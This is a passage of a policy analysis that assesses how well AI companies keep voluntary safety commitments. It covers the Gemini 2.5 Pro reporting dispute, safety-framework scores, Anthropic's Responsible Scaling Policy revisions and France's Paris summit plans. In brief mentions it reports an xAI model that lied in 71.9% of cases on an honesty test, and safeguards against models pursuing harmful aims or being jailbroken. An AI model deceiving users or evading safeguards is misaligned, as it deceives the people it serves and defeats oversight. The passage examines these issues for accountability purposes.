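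The comparison is fair in one respect, because every company can raise its own score by publishing more. It also shows how much people outside the companies can confirm, which matters to the public. But a company may have scored zero only because it published nothing about what it did, since only the sixth of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A promise may also have hardly applied to a company. The average score for protecting model weights was just 17%, but Wang and colleagues point out that some of the companies barely develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

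Scores can also be too high. Marking AI-generated content had the best average, at 92%, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All sixteen scored a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American safety institute, but membership does not show that a company shared anything. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse material. The researchers also accepted each company's account of its own practices as true because they could not inspect those practices themselves.

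Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September about 45%, while Apple, the last to sign, had only five months before evidence collection ended. The data cannot show that a longer commitment produces better conduct. The September group also had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the promises suited the first group's existing business. Six of the seven July signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical guidance on safety, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, level with the weaker companies in the September group. Early signing and forum membership therefore identify almost the same companies, and size or wealth might explain the scores as well as either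 does.

The study also cannot show how much of the sixteen companies' conduct the promises caused, because nobody scored the companies in the spring of 2023 to provide a baseline.

A different method produced similar results. A year after the first seven companies signed, *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the results showed good evidence of testing and work on marking content, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for reporting flaws, and public reports. Both assessments relied on the companies' own accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

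The method would suit the Seoul commitments better than it did the White House ones. At Seoul, companies promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the first six commitments, so publishing nothing counts against a company unless the exception for risky or commercially sensitive information applies. But Wang and colleagues' result on sharing information with governments suggests that such an exercise might find little. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on that measure, because they had signed agreements that let the American safety institute examine their models directly.

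### Access to models before release

Of the companies' promises, British ministers talked most about pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its public release. Its wording was also the least clear. In June 2023, months before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). "Priority" access need not come before release, and the stated purpose of the access was research into evaluation and safety.

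By the end of the Bletchley summit, news reports were describing a much firmer commitment than the chair's statement on testing. RNA News' *Top tech firms to let governments vet AI tools*, a typical report, said companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to let regulators test their latest products before release. When the UK government launched its safety institute that month, its *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced two testing partnerships, one with the American safety institute and one with the government of Singapore, but none with a company.

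In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments had "fallen through", which goes further than the evidence allows. If the companies had promised pre-release access, three of them broke that promise within months. If they had promised only to cooperate on testing, they might have been keeping it. Readers cannot settle the question from the published documents, which contain no such undertaking from any named company.

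According to Narayan, access had widened to almost every Western frontier model by August 2026, but the companies can still decide how much access to give. For its 2024 report *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people who evaluate models. Testers who can watch how a system behaves but do not know what was in its training data struggle to tell whether it has unexpected dangerous abilities. Many of the evaluators also thought that existing tests served companies better than the public or regulators. The number of models that reach an AI safety institute before release therefore shows little about how thoroughly anyone tested them. Some companies have since let outside evaluators work more closely with their staff.

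### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2024, Google had the best reputation for early access because it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini, its main family of models. A year later, it was the subject of the most public argument so far about whether a company had broken the Seoul commitments.

- **25 March 2025:** Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" release, and advertised it as beating its rivals by "meaningful margins". It published no safety results. Within days it had opened the model to all of its free users.
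- **2 April:** Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, explained that there was no report yet because the release was experimental. Such releases, in this account, served to collect feedback before a full launch.
- **9 April:** Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model.
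- **16 April:** Google published a short model card, 22 days after release. It did not mention outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with results for specific dangers. It reported significant improvements in areas including hacking, though not yet at a dangerous level, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.
- **Late June:** Google published a longer technical report.
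- **29 August:** PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published a letter of protest with 60 signatures from British parliamentarians.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". It relied mainly on the eighth Seoul commitment, which is about explaining the part that outsiders play in assessing models. The letter now has 63 signatories from both houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

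Google rejected the charge. In April it had called suggestions that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). In August it told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. It now named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outsiders. But it also said it had given the model to the British institute only after the release on 25 March.

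Whether Google broke its promise depends on the commitment and how strictly one reads it. The first commitment requires a company to assess a model's risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said that it had run its own tests before release, and nobody outside the company has evidence to the contrary. Giving the institute the model late does not breach this wording, because Google could judge that earlier outside testing was not appropriate. Even the campaign group PauseAI, in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, argued only that Google had violated the "spirit" of the first commitment, though it said Google had "explicitly" violated the eighth.

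The case against Google on the eighth commitment is stronger. In April, journalists asked Google about government testing, and it did not answer. Its documents then mentioned outside testers without naming them or saying whether they included any government. Google could reply that the commitment sets no deadline and does not say where the explanation must appear, so its statement to a magazine in August was enough. That reading is possible but not natural. A promise to explain who assesses a model is of little use if the company can wait five months, by which time hundreds of millions of people have had access to the model.

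The complaint may have fitted an older promise better. Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports, including its safety evaluations, on major new releases that were more powerful than existing models. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. The White House text ties the report to the release more closely than the Seoul text does, although it names no date.

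Much of the argument was about whether an "experimental" model counts as deployed. The parliamentarians held that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its label. Google acted as though a full safety report could wait for a later stage. Other companies have found similar ways around a promise to report. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many tests. This was a reasonable argument, since the definition of frontier AI compares a model with the most capable ones of the day, but OpenAI alone decided whether it held. Yet the company had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had considered worth a safety evaluation.

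Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for Google's delay. Google might not have finished its tests before release, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until a wider launch. The first would be much more serious, because Google would have released a model without knowing how dangerous it was. A body with the power to demand dated test records could have found out which was true. Journalists could only question the press office and report its answers, and it is still as hard to tell which explanation is right as it was in April 2025.

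Nobody was appointed to judge whether companies had kept their pledges, so campaigners also chose which ones to accuse. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies appeared to have broken their pledges too, and that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a research tool it released in February 2025. When 60 parliamentarians wrote to Google, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. None of these companies received such a letter, although xAI's omission was plainly worse than Google's delay.

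The pressure had some effect. Google declined to discuss the British institute's role in April, but when TIME asked in August, it disclosed the institute's involvement and named three other testers. Journalists and parliamentarians could quote the voluntary pledge, and a company that wanted to be seen as responsible eventually had to respond. But the disclosure came too late to affect the release, and Google did not have to accept that it had done anything wrong.

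The letter ended by asking Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which governments and outside groups tested it and when. These requests would make the next dispute much easier to resolve, because they specify what Google must do and what evidence should show that it did. Google would still decide for itself whether it had complied.

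## How firmly do the published frameworks bind the companies?

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which contain far more detail than the Seoul text for outsiders to hold them to. But the frameworks bind the companies only loosely, because each company judges its own compliance and can rewrite its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic, whose policy scored highest in the most detailed comparison, withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

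### The parts of a framework

METR found nine recurring elements in the twelve frameworks. They fall into four groups: thresholds, safeguards, conditions for halting, and rules about who decides. OpenAI's 2025 framework shows how these work together to address the risk of biological weapons.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the novices could have done using the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model crossing the threshold.

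The company then has to test for the ability, and a careless test makes a model look safer than it is. Only seven of the twelve companies committed to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing, and nine said when or how often they would test. Naver, the South Korean internet company, chose to test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold.

Safeguards protect a model's weights from theft and limit what users can do with the model. To address misuse, OpenAI aims to resist "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model past its protections), detect harmful use, and restrict some abilities to vetted users. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA promised safeguards without naming any capability threshold that would trigger them, so outsiders cannot tell when stronger ones are required.

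OpenAI said it would halt development of a "Critical" model that lacked safeguards, but did not say whether it would withdraw one already in use. Staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges what level the model has reached and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can reverse their decision.

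### The SaferAI scores

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined what all twelve documents commit their authors to. For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

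- **Identification:** how the company finds risks, including ones nobody has foreseen.
- **Analysis:** how much risk the company will accept, and how it measures whether it is within that limit.
- **Treatment:** what safeguards the company will use, and how it checks that they work.
- **Governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it.

Two researchers first scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework never mentions it, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Two others then reviewed the scores. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

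| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
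| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copies the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion. The researchers accept that their yardstick is aspirational, but a company could triple the median score using only promises its rivals have already put in writing. This helps answer the complaint that a young industry cannot match aviation. The gap between the median and the imaginary company is widest in governance, where other industries have long had boards, auditors and risk officers. In analysis, even the best commitments add up to only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet.

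The 54% may make the industry look slightly better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five has the top score, and Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may write ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to act on them.

Companies kept the most discretion over their most expensive decisions, such as whether to pause development. Most of the frameworks qualify the promise to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of halting development when its safeguards fall short. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to keep the system running even if they are.

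A risk tolerance is the most harm, at a given probability, that a company is willing to accept. Without one, nobody can judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of such an event it would accept. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, also without a probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

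Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described in detail the role of an executive responsible for carrying out its framework, and seven did not mention internal audit. Anthropic also promised an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, while one that breaks detailed promises can score well. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for commitments regardless of their quality, so a threshold set far too high still earns marks. They adapted their criteria from an earlier proposal by SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores,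 so readers can check them.

### When a company breaks or rewrites its rules

Precise rules are easier to check, but they do not guarantee compliance. In August 2025 xAI pledged not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This was one of the few numerical thresholds in any framework. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring. xAI responded that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the threshold was a number, outsiders could spot the problem within days, but they had no way to stop the release.

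Vague rules lead to arguments about wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model itself pursuing harmful aims. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that the company said it had no robust test for this ability. If so, the safeguards depended on a condition that OpenAI could not reliably measure.

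Companies have also changed their frameworks. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft thresholds for hacking, and the final version in August dropped those thresholds and the commitment to outside testing. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in 2025, replaced a threshold for AI-driven research progress, set at about twice the 2020–2024 rate, with a reference to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but neither gave a clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether they were correcting their frameworks or weakening them.

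### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has explained its revisions much more fully, so its policy is the best record of how a voluntary promise changes under pressure. The first version, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic set detailed requirements only for the lower levels and left the fourth and above mostly undefined.

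The early revisions were small, and several loosened the rules. In its public log, Anthropic (2026) describes four shortcomings in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The October 2024 version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for each safety level before reaching it. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third-level safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round its protections.

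Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the policy's basic terms. It listed the safeguards that Anthropic planned to adopt whatever its rivals did, and separately listed more demanding ones that it recommended for the whole industry. The company wrote of the second list, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," and the current version (3.4, 2026) keeps that wording.

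#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) argued in announcing the change that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The company had taken precautions anyway, but the uncertain evidence did little to persuade rivals or governments to do the same.

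It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards needed at higher levels in place alone. A company would probably need help from national security agencies to meet the strictest security standard proposed by RAND, an American research organisation. The main argument, though, was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

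Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" (quoted by Gallagher) to declare that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also accepted that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to stop unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

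Karnofsky's argument is the more troubling of the two because it applies to every framework in which the company judges its own tests. The harsher the consequence of crossing a threshold, the more tempted the company is to conclude that no model has crossed it. But this is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company judge the tests as it is to soften the consequence.

#### What replaced the pause

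Anthropic has mostly replaced its duty to stop with a duty to explain why it is continuing. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must say whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it believes that the industry as a whole is imposing high risks, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to them, it must explain that comparison. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

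Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety targets, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, though Anthropic judged the result itself. The goal is nonbinding, but it has a deadline and a measurable target, so it does better on the four-part test than a firm promise to keep risk "acceptable".

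Anthropic still has a conditional duty to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that most worries Anthropic's critics. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

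#### The critics

Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. She also criticizes Anthropic for writing a separate, thinner document to comply with California's law on safety frameworks shortly before the law took effect. The detailed policy is therefore voluntary, and the legally binding document contains few firm duties. Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

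In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included the abandoned pause in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with a list of the company's costly decisions, such as delaying its powerful Mythos model and supporting the California law. Zvi, in his commentary on the exchange, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the cost was substantial. These decisions are evidence about the people now running Anthropic, but they do not oblige it to make similar ones in the future.

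The objection I find hardest to answer on Anthropic's behalf is about timing.

Anthropic conceded that there was not yet a race of the kind it feared, in which rivals press ahead with weak protections while a careful developer pauses. It had also met its third-level requirements at reasonable cost. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before facing that choice. Still, it is better for a company to say in advance that it does not expect to keep a promise. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

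#### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, tightening some parts and loosening others. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

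Version 3.4, of 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. It also reduces guaranteed access to the complete report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. The most consequential change concerns the threshold for automated AI research. One way for a model to cross it is to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that a model would not count as crossing it if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The company reasoned that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. But crossing the threshold also makes an outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted report, so the narrower definition postpones that review.

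The company can still be more cautious than its framework requires. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time.

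### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's promise to pause was never quite unconditional. Long before version 3.0 of its policy, the 2025 version stated that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own model would then add little risk.

Other companies have similar clauses. OpenAI's framework lets it consider competitors' practices when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. Google DeepMind added a provision in 2025 that allows it to justify releasing a model because the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model might not meet it if a rival's model had the same ability.

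The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company prevents little harm by withholding an equally capable one. But the reasoning causes trouble when several companies use it. Suppose one company releases a model with weak protections against biological misuse. A second relaxes its own filters because its model adds little risk, and a third does the same after comparing its model with the other two. Each has followed its framework, but the public now has three poorly protected models, and an attacker blocked by one company can turn to another.

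The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. This is true and explains why companies want these clauses, but the fourth Seoul commitment makes no exception for what competitors do. The companies' recent statements in favour of slowing down also depend on competitors. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one, but only if leading developers in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute noted that none had offered to pause first.

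### The AI Safety Index

The institute's July 2026 index is the most recent broad comparison, and it covers the companies' conduct as well as their documents. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

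| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral AI | F | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still ranked first despite retreating from its most important promise, keeping its C+ from the previous winter and receiving the best grade for a framework. The institute credited its lead to relatively strong transparency, an established framework, technical research and governance.

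Mistral, which came last in its first appearance in the index, repeated to AFP the complaint about open-weight models that it had made to Axios, saying that the index was designed for closed ones. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports the exchange. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as the one on protecting a model's safeguards from retraining, which is very hard for a developer that has released the weights. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and all three ranked higher. Many of the other indicators, such as whistleblower protection, have nothing to do with how a company distributes its models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that it had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not answered the survey. Mistral said that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

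## What did France plan for the February 2025 summit?

At Seoul the companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, so Paris was the natural place to check which of them had done so. The French hosts planned to review the old promises, not to replace them with a treaty or other binding rules, although some of what French officials and advisers wrote and said in 2024 can suggest otherwise. Their main project was an international foundation to fund "public interest AI", such as open datasets and tools that poorer countries could use.

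### An end to new voluntary commitments

The fullest early account of France's plans comes from Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business leader whom President Emmanuel Macron had appointed as his special envoy for the summit. In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July 2024, she said that the first two summits had done a great job of agreeing voluntary commitments, but that it was time to "stop just doing incremental voluntary commitments and move to concrete actions".

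The actions she went on to list were not laws, although that statement on its own sounds like a call for them. The most important was public interest AI, which meant helping countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia get computing power, data and practical training. On jobs, she wanted countries to share good practice, such as the German tradition of discussing new technology with trade unions.

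The host, Tammy Haddad, later asked about testing and whether France would refine the existing arrangements or leave them alone. Bouverot wanted no further voluntary commitments on testing either. France would "take stock of what has been agreed" and follow the work of the network of safety institutes. So it did not plan to add to the Seoul commitments or strengthen them.

Haddad said that "voluntary" basically meant no one was checking, and asked how such commitments could become actual rules around the world. Bouverot answered that "standard setting is really the way to go", along with publishing where each company stands against the standards. She thought it was normal to start with trust and wanted to move on from there. She did not mention a treaty, a regulator for frontier models or penalties. She soon asked what red teaming meant to ordinary citizens, and said the summit should talk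 about detecting cancer, changing education and fighting climate change.

### How standards and public reporting would work

A technical standard sets out one agreed way to do or measure something. Committees of companies, public bodies and researchers usually write these standards. Bouverot did not explain in detail how her idea would work, but it is easy to apply to the Seoul commitments.

To test how much a model helps people make biological weapons, a committee would standardize the trial with volunteers, setting their task, their training, the time they have, and whether the testers must first remove the model's safeguards. Every company would run that trial on each new model and publish the result in the same form, so that anyone could compare the companies.

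Bouverot described a simpler kind of testing, in which testers give a model a fixed set of questions and check that the answers make sense. She compared this to testing a medicine, which researchers can do without always understanding how it works. She suggested building on the public leaderboards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

Her proposal does better on the four-part test than the Seoul text, though not on every question. A standard can define what counts as keeping a pledge if it includes a pass mark. Committees would find it much easier to agree on how to measure an AI model's help with a weapon than on how much help is too much. If they settled only the measurement, each company would still choose its own limit. Ministers at Seoul had already taken on the harder task of setting shared thresholds, but never produced an authoritative set.

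The evidence would also improve, but it would still come from the companies, because Bouverot asked for results to be published and did not mention an auditor. Her examples of results that should be public were privacy risks, speed of response, and ability in languages such as Spanish or French. She accepted that each country would want to keep its national security tests to itself, and governments are likely to include tests for help with biological weapons or hacking among them. The public would therefore learn more about ordinary product quality than about the severe risks that the Seoul commitments are meant to control.

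No one would be assigned to judge the results. Customers, journalists and campaigners could draw their own conclusions, which would be of some use. When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's numerical limit on dishonesty, outsiders noticed within days, and standard scores would give them many more chances to spot such failures. But a company that did badly, or stopped publishing, would face only bad publicity and perhaps lost sales. A standard has legal force only if a law or contract requires people to follow it. Some legislatures have since required safety reporting, but Bouverot did not propose that the summit call for such laws.

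### The binding organisation that France did not pursue

A French proposal for binding rules appeared in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), a report that reached Macron in March 2024. Bouverot had co-chaired the commission with the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission counted at least fifty international AI initiatives and complained that they had produced only non-binding analysis, declarations and recommendations. It recommended that a coalition of like-minded countries use the French summit to start founding a World AI Organization.

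Under the treaty, the organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It would also assess the state of knowledge, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and choose priorities for projects of worldwide benefit. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats. Representatives of research, non-profits, companies and local territories would share the other half, because the commission thought states alone could not govern a technology developed largely by private firms. A separate technical body with strong guarantees of impartiality could write the standards.

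This would have answered the first question of the four-part test and partly answered the second and third. The commission was vague on the fourth. It said states would apply the treaty in their own territory, but not what should happen to a company or member country that broke the standards.

The report is probably the main reason people might think France planned a binding agreement, but it was advice to the government, whose own plans moved steadily away from it. By July, Bouverot was talking about standards and publication. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, published shortly before the event, said that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and that existing initiatives needed coordination instead.

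On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, Bouverot told the foreign affairs committee of the French National Assembly to expect a foundation for public interest AI, a coalition for sustainable AI, and a final declaration reflecting a consensus on inclusive development (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). When an MP asked what concrete conclusion she hoped for, she replied that the summit's purpose was too broad to reduce to a single point.

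By then the draft declaration was public. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) contains a version dated 30 January, titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", with the number of participating countries still blank. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy that circulated among EU governments, also leaves that number blank. Statements of this kind are not legally binding, including the Paris Statement that governments adopted.

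The government took up the commission's proposal for a public interest AI fund, but not its proposal for a World AI Organization. The commission had proposed about €500 million a year for the fund. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Bruno Fuchs, put the budget of the planned foundation at €2.5 billion over five years, which is the same rate. Bouverot did not explain why the government had chosen only the fund. One plausible reason is that a treaty among like-minded countries would have fitted badly with a summit meant to include both the United States and China.

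### From "safety" to "action"

The series had begun as the AI Safety Summit, and South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the name of the second meeting. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. In the July interview, Bouverot explained that talk of safety tended to focus on risks and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot", and that after two summits the hosts wanted to show "that you're not just meeting to meet". *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, equated "action" with the adoption of AI. Days before the summit, *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) reported that some people who worked on AI safety were worried about the change.

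The new name matched the views of the commission that Bouverot had co-chaired. The commission answered no to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" but urged vigilance. It noted that no AI could yet outdo humans at every task, let alone threaten humanity, and said such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize" and could not be the basis of the whole French approach. It was more concerned about a few countries and companies controlling the most advanced systems, and about changes to jobs and the loss of cultural and linguistic diversity.

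Citing a RAND study, the commission argued that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. That was a fair summary of the evidence on the models of 2023, but by the end of 2025 developers' warnings about their new models had made it out of date. The commission had allowed for being wrong, since it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks early. On 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, the government announced INESIA, a French counterpart to the safety institutes.

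Bouverot's view of where the danger lies also differed from the one in the Seoul commitments. In the interview, held on the day that a fault involving Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world, Haddad asked whether such failures put more pressure on the organisers. Bouverot replied that chatbots were not critical systems, and that losing access to one is annoying but will not delay a flight. She said governments should look at how particular industries, such as airlines, use the models, and apply the kind of procedures those industries already have for other innovations.

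This works well for accidents. If an airline uses a model to schedule maintenance, the aviation authority can demand proof that the model is reliable. But the Seoul thresholds mostly deal with deliberate misuse and loss of control. Someone who uses a general chatbot to plan an attack is not a customer of any regulated industry, so no industry's procedures would catch the danger. A government that considers only how models are used has little reason to ask a developer to halt a model before release.

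### French sovereignty and open models

France also had strategic reasons for changing the summit's focus. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget (2024) argued that Paris had given frontier risks a lower priority to promote its own vision of openness and innovation. That vision seemed at least partly meant to oppose the American and British habit of treating AI as a security problem. French officials suspected that security rules would protect the companies already in the lead, most of them American.

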